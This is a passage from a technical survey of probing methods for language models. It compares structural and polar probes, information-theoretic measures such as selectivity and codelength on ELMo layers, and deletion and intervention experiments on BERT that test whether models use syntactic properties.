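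In ordinary text, the probe also did worse on edges far below the root of the tree, and at a depth of ten it was no better than the distances between the raw vectors. But the distance between two words in the sentence seems to have a stronger effect than their depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", *fox* and *protects* are the most deeply embedded subject and verb, but they are also next to each other. The probe recovered such inner pairs more often than the outer ones.

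The Polar Probe, a variant of the structural probe that also reads grammatical relations, produced more wrong trees than right ones when a single prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb. In sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link the verb to the adjacent noun as well as to the subject. It made more errors when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, so that the verb form could fit either. The probe did somewhat better on BERT-large than on the left-to-right models. In those models, the vector for *mouse* is complete before the verb appears, so only the verb's vector can bring the two words closer together.

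Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a word's surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns the word a lower probability, had only weak and inconsistent effects on the probe. They expect probes to work better on nonsensical sentences than on links between distant words. That agrees with the results for odd combinations of real words, but less well with those for invented words, which differ from real words in more than predictability.

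They suggest several possible causes for the distance effect. The probe may have learned a bias from training data full of short edges, the network may store syntax in a form that no linear map can read accurately, or the network itself may lose information about distant words. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these causes. On ordinary text, the probes still did far better than the raw vectors for all but the deepest structures.

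### Scoring each grammatical relation separately

Vigneaux and colleagues broke the UUAS down by grammatical relation for 42 relations on the Penn Treebank. The probe was best at relations with a nearly fixed form, such as the links inside *as well as* or between a passive verb and its auxiliary. It was worst at relations that join two clauses, like the one between *burned* and *forgot* in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Frequency does not explain the difference, since the sentences used for scoring contain 286 passive auxiliaries and 293 adverbial clauses, but the probe did far better on the auxiliaries.

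Two properties of a relation predicted most of the variation. One is how far apart its words usually are, and the other is how diverse its heads are. Vigneaux and colleagues measured diversity with a version of entropy that takes account of similarity:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often the word $x$ is the head, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of two heads, from 0 to 1, based on their fastText vectors. Two equally common heads have an entropy of 1 bit if their similarity is 0, but only 0.42 bits if it is 0.5. A relation whose heads are all near-synonyms therefore counts as having little diversity.

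For BERT-base, a regression on these properties explained 74% of the variation between relations. According to its coefficients, doubling the distance between the words lowers the share of recovered edges by about 17 percentage points, and each extra bit of head diversity lowers it by about 8. (The regression also includes the spread of the distances.) The diversity of the dependents had no similar effect. In four other models, including GPT-J-6B, the effects had the same signs and the regression explained between 61% and 75% of the variation.

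The same regression explained only 20% for the RoBERTa model trained on shuffled sentences, and the effect of distance almost disappeared. The pattern therefore doesn't come only from the treebank or the scoring method. Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of head diversity as a sign that the network's abstraction is limited. If a network represented "object of a verb" as a fully abstract relation, the variety of verbs shouldn't matter.

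A regression on 42 relations cannot fully separate distance from grammatical complexity, because relations that span many words often join clauses. The adverb experiment is better evidence that distance itself matters, since the adverbs leave the link between subject and verb unchanged.

The probe's accuracy did not fall equally with distance for every relation, though. It hardly fell for clauses that complete a verb's meaning, such as *he needs cookies* in "I think he needs cookies", even though these can be many words from the verb.

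Chen and Chin's questions provide further evidence that the probe responds to more than word distance. The eater and the verb are next to each other in both "What did she see him eat?" and "What did she think he ate?", but the probe places them closer together in the second. The pronoun and the tense also differ, which could affect the result. To check this, Chen and Chin kept the text the same but swapped in the model's internal vector for a different main verb. In 8 of 13 models, the swap changed the probe distances of two word pairs in opposite directions, as their theory predicts. The differences in probe distance between question types were modest, about 5% to 20% of the usual distance.

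### Following the tree through the layers

*Derivational Probing (2025)* uses the structural probe to ask in what order a network builds a tree. It separates the links between the main verb and its direct dependents from the links inside smaller phrases, such as the subject. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers train a new matrix on a weighted average of the vectors up to that layer, and calculate the UUAS $S_\ell$ for each group of links. The expected layer is the average layer at which the score improves:

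$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,(S_\ell - S_{\ell-1})}{S_L - S_0}$$

If the score rises from 40 to 60 at layer 1 and to 70 at layer 2, the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 30, or 1.33.

In BERT, links inside phrases had lower expected layers than links to the main verb, which suggests that BERT builds trees from the bottom up. In GPT-2, both kinds of links appeared at about the same depth.

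Word distance may partly explain why links to the main verb appear in later layers of BERT than links inside phrases. In "The concert caused a major stir", an example from *Derivational Probing*, links to the main verb span two words on average, and links inside the phrases span 1.3. Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers of BERT are better at recovering long links, so the links to the main verb might appear later just because they are longer. *Derivational Probing* does not control for link length, and it acknowledges that meaning may also influence its results.

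The paper also reports that BERT makes errors in subject–verb agreement when it links the subject to the verb at the wrong depth. This evidence is weak because BERT-base failed on only 16 of 1,000 sentence pairs and BERT-large on 17, and the links came too early in BERT-base but too late in BERT-large.

This method assumes the original hypothesis and adds a claim about timing. It also loosens the hypothesis slightly. Each depth has its own matrix, so the distances can follow the tree in different directions of the vector space at different depths.

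### Adding labels and directions

The structural probe ignores the labels and directions of the edges in a dependency tree. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell calculate that a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without labels or directions, but just over a billion with them. A probe that also has to predict labels and directions can gain less from guessing common tree shapes.

*Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) introduced DepProbe, which adds a second matrix to the structural probe. This matrix is a linear classifier that predicts each word's relation to its head from that word's vector alone. DepProbe chooses the word most likely to be the root and points every edge away from it. In "Maria gave him flowers", choosing *gave* as the root is enough to make the other three words its dependents.

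On multilingual BERT in 13 languages, DepProbe found the right head for 67% of words on average, and both the right head and the right label for 60%. A full parser that also retrained BERT reached 91% and 88%, but it adjusted 183 million weights, compared with DepProbe's 127,000. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues thus show that a linear probe can recover much of a complete tree. This result neither strengthens nor weakens the hypothesis about distances, because the labels come from a separate classifier that reads a different layer. A word can reveal its likely relation without any particular geometry, as with *the*, which is nearly always a determiner.

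The Polar Probe rests on a stronger geometric claim. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) propose that the distance between two words shows whether they are syntactically linked, and that the direction from one to the other shows the type of link and which word is the head. They train a single matrix so that squared distances match distances in the syntax tree, edges of the same type are parallel and edges of different types are perpendicular. They then label each edge with the type whose average direction is closest to it, and identify the head by whether the edge points along that direction or against it.

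At layer 16, the Polar Probe found both the right head and the right label for 70.2% of words in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B. On a measure of how well the directions separate types of relation, where chance is 50%, the Polar Probe scored 95%, the raw vectors 80% and the structural probe 74%. On a network with random weights, the Polar Probe stayed at 50%, so it cannot create these directions from arbitrary vectors. The 80% for the raw vectors suggests that parts of speech partly explain the separation, since an article linked to a noun is almost always its determiner.

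Parallel edges and exact tree distances are not fully compatible. For "The cat chased the mouse", let $s$, $o$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors for subjects, objects and determiners.

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| chased | 0 |
| cat | $s$ |
| mouse | $o$ |
| the (cat) | $s + v$ |
| the (mouse) | $o + v$ |

The two articles are four edges apart in the tree, but their squared distance is only 2 because the two determiner steps cancel. The other nine distances are correct. The four linked pairs are still at distance 1 and every other pair is further apart, so the minimum spanning tree is the correct tree.

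This would explain why the Polar Probe's UUAS matched that of the structural probe despite its extra task. The Polar Probe describes a richer geometry than Hewitt and Manning's, because direction also carries information, but that geometry cannot reproduce every tree distance exactly. The probe's success therefore strengthens the claim that linked words are close together, but weakens the claim that all distances follow the tree.

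In the 2025 experiment with added adverbs, the Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's as words got farther apart. Diego-Simón and colleagues think learning the relations may make a probe rely less on how close the words are. Both probes read the same vectors, so at least part of the structural probe's loss of accuracy on distant words comes from how researchers train it, not from what the network stores.

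## Do the definitions give different verdicts on the same model?

Researchers have applied several of these measures to the same two layers of ELMo, and the measures do not all give the same layer the better score. To tell whether such results contradict each other, we need to know which part of a probe's score each measure reflects. We can start with the equation from Zhu and Rudzicz.

### One equation for most of the measures

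In this equation, a probe's loss is the entropy of the label, minus the mutual information between label and representation, plus the probe's own error. Suppose that researchers train probes on two representations of the same text, A and B. If they subtract one loss from the other, the entropy of the label cancels:

$$\mathrm{loss}_A-\mathrm{loss}_B=\big[I(T;R_B)-I(T;R_A)\big]+\big[\mathrm{KL}_A-\mathrm{KL}_B\big]$$

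The first bracket is the difference in information, and the second is the difference between the two probes' errors. If both networks are invertible, so that each word's vector identifies its sentence and position, the first bracket is zero. One representation can then have a lower loss only if its probe comes closer to the true probabilities, so the entire difference in loss reflects how easily the information can be extracted.

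Mao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the training of language models. If a maths problem has a unique answer, the problem already determines it. Training therefore cannot add information about the answer, but it can increase the usable information in the vectors the model computes from the problem.

A probe's error has two sources. The probe family may not contain the true probabilities, and training on limited data may not find the best probe in the family. Suppose that tags have an entropy of 1.75 bits and that the vectors contain 1.70 bits about them, so the lowest possible loss is 0.05 bits. If the best linear probe has a loss of 0.30 bits and the trained one has a loss of 0.40, the family accounts for 0.25 bits of error and training for 0.10. Usable information is 1.45 bits, because its definition subtracts only the error due to the family. Hewitt and colleagues therefore describe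 it as a complement to description length, which also reflects how many examples a probe needs.

The online codelength includes both sources of error at every stage of training. If $n_i$ is the number of labels in block $i$ and $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the error of the probe that encodes them, the average codelength for $n$ labels is

$$n\,H(T\mid R)+\sum_i n_i\,\mathrm{KL}_i$$

The uniform code for the first block counts as a probe that gives every label the same probability. The first term is the same for any two invertible networks, so the network with the longer code is the one whose probes made larger errors while learning.

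The equation does not cover the structural probe, which predicts distances rather than probabilities, or accuracy, which can lead to a very different conclusion from the loss. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, a linear probe predicted the letter of the correct answer to four-way multiple-choice questions. For one model, the probe was right 66% of the time, but its cross-entropy was 1.307, slightly above the label entropy of 1.267, so the lower bound on mutual information was negative.

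The bound is probably negative because the probe was underconfident. If a probe gives its top answer a probability of 0.29 and the other three about 0.24 each, and its top answer is right 66% of the time, its cross-entropy is 1.307 nats. If it gave the same top answers a probability of 0.66, its cross-entropy would be 1.01 nats and the bound would rise to 0.25. The probe's accuracy is therefore a better guide than the bound to whether the vectors contain the answer.

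Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments show how much the unit matters. They ranked their probe settings by the gap between the real and control tasks, once in accuracy and once in cross-entropy, and the rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.06 to 0.13. They treated this as a strong baseline. The correlation between selectivity and the gain from a control function was about as high, so they concluded that those two measures agree well. A more natural conclusion is that neither pair agrees, and that changing from accuracy to bits is enough to reorder the settings.

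### Which ELMo layer is better for parts of speech?

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe correctly tagged 97.2% of words from ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% from its second. Selectivity subtracts the probe's accuracy on random tags from its accuracy on the real ones, and it reverses the order, with 26.0 for layer 1 and 31.4 for layer 2. Accuracy on the random tags was 71.2% for layer 1 and 65.2% for layer 2, so layer 2 is more selective only because words are harder to memorise from it.

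Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may owe its small lead in accuracy to word identity, which helps a probe guess the tag and is easier to read from layers closer to the input, but they do not conclude that layer 2 is better. They also report that layer 2 was more selective with every probe on both tasks, but in their figures, a bilinear probe predicting the head of each word had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

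Voita and Titov used the same treebank and a probe with two hidden layers. Their online code for the real tags took 96 kilobits with layer 1 and 115 with layer 2. The difference is only 0.02 bits per tag, but layer 1 had the shorter code with every random seed, while which layer had the higher accuracy depended on the seed.

Voita and Titov's codes for the random tags took 515 kilobits with layer 1 and 717 with layer 2. If we subtract the code lengths for the real tags, much as selectivity subtracts accuracies, the gap is 419 kilobits for layer 1 and 602 for layer 2, so layer 2 again scores higher. The reversal therefore comes from subtracting between the real and control tasks, whether in accuracy or bits.

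Conditional probing tests Hewitt and Liang's explanation directly. It reduced layer 1's lead over layer 2 from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Hewitt and colleagues used a linear probe on OntoNotes, a different collection of English text, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from the Penn Treebank.

Together, these results suggest that parts of speech are slightly easier to read from layer 1, but the ranking can differ for other properties. Voita and Titov also tested named entities and relations between nouns, and for both, layer 2 gave slightly higher accuracy and a slightly shorter online code. For relations, accuracy was 75.2% with layer 1 and 77.0% with layer 2, and the online codes took 8.8 and 8.6 kilobits. The variational code was still shorter with layer 1 for both properties, so these differences are too small to rank the layers.

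### A trained network against an untrained one

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained type-level layer but had random weights above it. They used the edge probing tasks of Tenney, Xia and colleagues, in which a probe receives only the vectors of the words it has to label. The table shows the results for layer 1, with accuracy converted into error rates.

| Property | Errors, trained (%) | Errors, untrained (%) | Ratio | Online code, trained (kilobits) | Online code, untrained (kilobits) | Ratio |
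|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 2.2 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 192 | 294 | 1.5 |
| Phrase type | 13.6 | 22.4 | 1.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1.9 |
| Dependency label | 6.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 74 | 106 | 1.4 |
| Named entities | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 27 | 35 | 1.3 |
| Semantic roles | 8.1 | 15.6 | 1.9 | 212 | 365 | 1.7 |
| Coreference | 7.1 | 9.3 | 1.3 | 51 | 65 | 1.3 |
| Relations between nouns | 24.8 | 30.9 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 1.3 |

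Accuracy and codelength give much the same verdict on trained and random networks when accuracy is read as an error rate. For parts of speech, accuracy is 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with the random one, so the random network leads to twice as many errors, while its code is only 1.5 times as long. The two ratios are close across the seven properties. Voita and Titov argue that accuracy fails to reflect the difference between the networks, but this apparent conflict with codelength comes from treating equal steps in accuracy near 100% as equal improvements.

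The two kinds of code rank the trained and untrained networks differently in one case. For coreference in layer 2, the variational code was shorter for the untrained network (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8 kilobits), although the trained network had higher accuracy and a shorter online code.

The codelengths also show how much a random network gains from context. For parts of speech, the codelength at the type-level layer was 462 kilobits. Context saved 270 of these in the trained network and 168 in the random one, or 62% as much. For phrase types, it saved 579 kilobits in the trained network and 68 in the random one, or only 12% as much. A random mixture of neighbouring words apparently helps much more with predicting a word's part of speech than with predicting a phrase's type.

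In a similar comparison by Hewitt and Liang, a probe with one hidden layer tagged 97.1% of words correctly from an untrained network and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer, so accuracy showed no benefit from training. Selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe on ELMo relied less on word identity.

That argument depends on the untrained network making words easier to identify, which does not always happen. Li and colleagues found that random weights made the control task harder on GPT-2. The results may differ because Hewitt and Liang's untrained network received ELMo's trained type-level embeddings as input. Selectivity can therefore favour or penalise an untrained network depending on which of its layers are random.

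The structural probe missed 1.7 times as many tree edges on an untrained recurrent network as on ELMo's first layer. The ratio for part-of-speech errors was at least as large. The two networks differ more when their scores are compared with a baseline that links each word to the next. ELMo's first layer scored 28 points above this baseline, and the untrained network scored 11 points above it.

Mutual information is the same for both networks if both are invertible. This is an assumption, because the proof of invertibility for left-to-right transformers does not cover ELMo. If it holds, the whole 102-kilobit difference between the part-of-speech codes comes from the probes' errors. That would also explain why Zhang and Bowman's untrained network fell far behind only when the probe had few labels.

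### The verdicts side by side

The table collects the results for both comparisons. Where two figures appear, the first belongs to layer 1 or to the trained network.

| Measure | Layer 1 or layer 2, part of speech | Trained or untrained ELMo | What the measure reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Layer 1 (97.2%, 96.6%) | Trained (97.8%, 95.7%) | How often one trained probe is right |
| Selectivity | Layer 2 (26.0, 31.4) | Trained (26.0, 20.6) | The lead of real tags over memorised ones |
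| Mutual information | Equal if invertible | Equal if invertible | What an unlimited reader could learn |
| Conditional usable information | Layer 1 (0.22, 0.20 bits) | No figure for ELMo | What a linear reader gains beyond the word |
| Online codelength | Layer 1 (96, 115 kilobits) | Trained (192, 294 kilobits) | Final quality and the labels needed to reach it |
| Structural probe | Does not apply | Trained (77.0%, 59.8%) | Whether distances follow the syntax tree |

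The figures come from different probes and texts, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable. The accuracy and codelength for the trained and untrained networks come from edge probing. The selectivity figures are for a linear probe of part-of-speech tags, and the structural probe measures trees instead.

Some of the disagreements are factual, and experiments can settle them. Hewitt and Liang attributed layer 1's lead to word identity, and conditional probing showed that this explanation was about half right. Whether the two networks are invertible is also a factual question. If a network gave many words with different tags the same vector, the two networks would no longer have equal mutual information, and some of the difference in codelength would reflect a real loss of information.

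The two networks tie in mutual information even though the trained one gives a shorter code, because a probe with unlimited data and capacity could learn as much from either. A probe with limited data learns faster from the trained network. Researchers who want to know what training on text has achieved should use codelength or usable information.

Selectivity is the only measure that favours layer 2, because the probe predicts the random tags less accurately from layer 2 than from layer 1. This is a reason to ask whether layer 1's accuracy depends on word identity, but conditional probing is a better way to test that.

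### Disagreements in newer models

Studies of newer models have usually compared two or three measures at a time. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. They trained linear probes for seven properties and scored each probe by F1 and by its variational codelength as a share of the codelength for the same model before training.

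F1 rose with model size for both syntactic and semantic properties. The codelength ratio ended at similar values across sizes for syntactic properties such as parts of speech, but was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the larger models for semantic properties such as named entities and sentiment. Larger models are therefore better at representing syntax as measured by F1, but not as measured by the codelength ratio.

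This need not be a contradiction, because each model's ratio uses its own untrained version as the baseline. Suppose training shortens the code from 100 kilobits to 40 in a small model and from 80 to 32 in a large one. Both ratios are 0.4, although the large model has the shorter code. The ratio measures how much training improved a model, not how easy the trained model is to read. F1 also doesn't measure mutual information, although van der Wal and colleagues describe it as a measure of "information content".

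The choice of measure also affects which layer ranks best. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) used ten models with up to 32 billion parameters to predict 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or emotionally positive people find them. In the models that read in both directions, the best layer was in the last fifth of layers in 30% of cases by $R^2$, but in only 7% by selectivity. In the left-to-right models, that was true in less than 1% of cases by either measure.

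Their selectivity is $R^2$ on the real ratings minus $R^2$ on shuffled ones. The shuffled score was always negative, between −0.58 and −0.01, because a probe that fits noise predicts new words worse than the average rating does. Subtracting it therefore raises the selectivity. For example, a layer that scores 0.50 on the real ratings and −0.02 on shuffled ones would have a selectivity of 0.52, while a layer that scores 0.45 and −0.20 would have 0.65, even though the ratings are harder to read from it. Some of the shift towards earlier layers could therefore reflect how strongly the probes overfit noise, so $R^2$ on the real ratings is the safer guide to the best layer.

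*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reported a similar result after probing Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters at 19 points during training. For the probabilities of word sequences, the control score was negative because none of the test sequences occurred in training, so selectivity was higher than the raw score. For the length of a word's dependency edge and its depth in the tree, selectivity was negative at every point in training, because a random label fixed for each word was easier to predict than the real one, which depends more on the rest of the sentence.

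The score for tree depth rose steadily during training, which suggests that these models learned something about it despite the negative selectivity. The control scores barely changed, so for many properties the selectivity curve was the raw curve shifted up or down. The study also checked whether a signal from the model's gradients came before each property's fastest improvement. With selectivity, it did for 11 of 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger, and with raw scores, it did for 10 in each. Selectivity and raw scores lead to almost the same conclusions about change when the control score stays nearly constant, as it did here but not between the two ELMo layers.

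*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that the pattern seen in ELMo also appears in modern language models. Probes with a hidden layer were more accurate than linear ones at identifying a word's lexeme, the dictionary entry it belongs to, but linear probes were more selective. Selectivity is hard to interpret for this property because a word's form usually determines its lexeme, so the real task is itself close to memorising one label for each word type.

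Raw scores can also mislead when they come from different data. Garg's transformers provided about the same share of the available gain on two kinds of data, although the gain itself nearly halved. Garg expresses such a share as a normalised score,

$$U=\frac{R^2_{\mathrm{probe}}-R^2_{\mathrm{floor}}}{R^2_{\mathrm{ceiling}}-R^2_{\mathrm{floor}}}$$

where the floor is the best score from a chosen simple part of the input and the ceiling is the best score from the full input.

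Garg also probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. $R^2$ was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but a simple measure of how thoroughly each cell had been sequenced already gave 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second. The normalised scores were closer, at 0.57 and 0.52. The ceilings for real data are estimates, and a ceiling that is too low would inflate the normalised score.

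Models with equal scores can also differ in how much they improve with further training. Mao and colleagues compared two versions of the language model OLMo-2, taken from different stages of its training. Both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same further training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one version reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%. This resembles two representations with the same loss but different learning curves, except that the further training changed the model's own weights and the figures are for the best runs, not the average.

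## When does it matter whether the model uses what a probe finds?

Mutual information, usable information, codelength and tree distances all describe what a researcher can read from a network's vectors, but they don't show whether the network uses that information. A network might encode the tense of every verb and still produce the same output if that information were removed. To test whether networks use a property, researchers have to train a network on a task that doesn't require the property and then probe it, or change the vectors and see whether the output changes.

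### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a property was useless, then probed them for that property. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. Because tense never varies in this set, it cannot help the network choose an answer. They made similar sets with only singular subjects and only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on ordinary samples of the same size.

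The table shows the accuracy of probes on a recurrent network that averages its word vectors into one sentence vector. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Word embeddings at the start | Ordinary training data (%) | Property held constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | GloVe | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Tense | Random | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | GloVe | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the subject | Random | 68.5 | 69.1 |
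| Number of the object | GloVe | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Number of the object | Random | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant barely changed the probes' accuracy. Much of that accuracy came from the GloVe embeddings, which already contain tense and number before task training. Probes still did better than chance when the embeddings started out random. They could not have been memorising words, because the words that reveal the property in the test sentences did not occur in the probe's training data.

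The filter's labels matched those of the probing benchmark only 88% to 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense set. But the ordinary samples contained far more of them, so the two columns should still differ if a model encodes tense because its task requires it.

In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used strings of the letters *a* and *b*, where the right answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random place in a random half of the strings. A probe could tell which strings contained a *c* well above chance, although the *c* was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant details when they have spare capacity. The probes had a hidden layer, so the experiments measure what a small nonlinear probe can extract.

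The same thing happens in current models that process images and text. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three such models questions like "is there a blue sphere in the image?" and trained linear probes on the vectors behind the one-word answer. The probes recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the colours of objects the question did not mention.

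They then gave the probes only the model's final scores for possible next words. The scores of *yes* and *no* mainly reflected things that alter the answer, such as noise in the image. When the probes got the scores of more of the top-scoring words, they could also recover the material and size of the sphere and, to some degree, the other objects. A property can therefore leave the answer unchanged and still affect the scores of words that the model will probably never output, so whether the model "uses" the property depends on which part of its output we count.

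Fedzechkina and colleagues describe their work in terms of the information bottleneck, a theory about mutual information, but linear probes measure usable information. The difference matters because they are concerned with leaks. Some companies let users see the scores of the top 20 words, and a user trying to extract private information from those scores can train any probe. The accuracy of a linear probe is therefore only a lower bound on what such a user could learn. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the strongest available probe is well suited to measuring these leaks.

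### Deleting a property

If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, deleting them from its vectors should make its predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the property and takes the classifier's weights for each label as a direction $w$. It then removes that direction from every vector $h$:

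$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

The old classifier can no longer tell the vectors apart, but a new one may find the property in other directions. INLP therefore repeats the two steps until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The altered vectors then go into BERT's word-prediction step.

Any damage to the vectors could hurt the predictions, so the team also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows results for BERT's last layer. Before the team removed any directions, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, which is high because the input included the words themselves.

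| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after deletion (%) | Words correct after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
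| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a property that a probe can read but this part of BERT does not need. Deleting them even improved the predictions slightly. Deleting parts of speech made the predictions much worse, especially for grammatical words. In a version of the experiment that hid the words from BERT, deleting the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to predict words like *rotate* and *say* in place of *and* and *of*.

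Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of deleting the property, and concluded that probing accuracy does not indicate a property's importance for the task. But raw accuracy is a poor basis for comparing properties, because always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time for named entities and only 11% for dependency labels. Ranking the properties by how much the probe improves on that guess gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word accuracy. Six properties are too few to establish that probing results predict importance, but the data do not show that the two are unrelated.

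The method also deletes only what a linear classifier can use, so it doesn't test whether the model uses other information in the vectors. When the team deleted the 12 tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, later layers recovered most of the information, and probes there scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The result also applies only to the layer tested. With the words hidden, phrase boundaries did matter in BERT's middle layers, so the network may have stopped using them before the last layer.

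### What else the deletion removes

In the table, the loss grows with the number of directions removed. Randomly removing 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's vectors, which leaves only 30, was nearly as harmful as removing the information about dependency labels.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and compared INLP with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which runs from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of the words with that label. LEACE removes the same number of directions and provably removes all linear information about the property. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT still predicted correctly, with the result of the matching random deletion in brackets.

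| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT uses them. With the other two methods, targeted deletion always did more harm. BERT does seem to use these properties, but far less than the first experiment suggested. Deleting dependency labels lowers performance by 7 to 15 percentage points instead of 85, and the 45 tags matter more than the dependency labels.

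A small example shows why INLP removes so much. Suppose that a vector has two coordinates,

$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

where $z$ is 1 for nouns and 0 for verbs, and $n$ is an unrelated quantity with the same average for both. The best linear classifier computes $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $z$ exactly. INLP therefore removes the direction (1, −1). What remains is the sum $x_1 + x_2 = z + 2n$, which still gives some indication of $z$, so INLP has to remove that too. Nothing is left, and $n$ is gone along with $z$. The average noun differs from the average verb only in the first coordinate, so mean projection removes (1, 0). This deletes $z$ in one step and leaves $n$ intact in the second coordinate.

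Even a gentle deletion can also remove correlated properties. To check for this, both teams gave the correct labels back to BERT as extra input and retrained its output step. Accuracy should recover if only the labels were missing. For dependency labels, it rose to 97% after mean projection but only to 87% after INLP. The recovery after mean projection was nearly complete, since Elazar and colleagues had found that retraining with added labels raises accuracy to 97% or 98% even when the vectors are undamaged.

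### Changing the value of a property

A researcher can also give a property a new value. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with *boy*. They judged each intervention with separately trained probes. The first measure, completeness, is how close the probe for the subject's number comes to the intended result. If the aim is to make *boy* plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8. The second measure is how little the intervention changes the reading of another property, here the number of *keys*. (They call this selectivity, but it has nothing to do with control tasks.)

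Every method traded one measure against the other, and none was reliable in all layers. Deletion was far less reliable than setting a new value. This may be partly because a deletion counts as complete only if the probe gives all values the same probability. The test also uses probes to decide whether an intervention worked, so it shares some of their problems.

Tucker, Qian and Levy applied the idea to syntax trees in *What if This Modified That?* (2021). They chose sentences with two possible trees, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word should be *were* if *the boy and the dog* is one phrase, and *was* if *the dog* starts a new clause. They trained structural probes on each layer of a large BERT model. They then kept the probe fixed and adjusted the word vectors in small steps until the probe's distances matched one of the trees. They passed the adjusted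 vectors through the remaining layers and compared the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

Distance probes shifted the predictions in the direction that grammar requires. When the team used the most effective probe to adjust any layer from 4 to 21, the tree with a joint phrase made plural verbs more likely than the other tree did. The effect was similar in sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where one tree calls for an adverb such as *immediately* and the other for a pronoun such as *she*. Depth probes had no consistent effect, which agrees with the earlier sign that depth is weaker evidence of a stored tree.

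They also tested a BERT model that other researchers had trained further to answer questions. Its task was to identify who had the telescope in sentences like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope". Probes recovered trees from this model's vectors very well, but adjusting the vectors to change the trees did not consistently change its answers. The model may not use the trees, or the adjusted vectors may have differed from normal ones in a way that did not affect its later layers.

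*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) objects that flexible interventions of this kind may cause collateral damage, which could itself explain a change in behaviour. Comparing two trees guards against this better than a random deletion does. Both adjustments start from the same sentence and use the same probe, so general damage should affect them about equally, rather than making *were* more likely under one tree and *was* more likely under the other.

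### Is a geometric claim easier to test?

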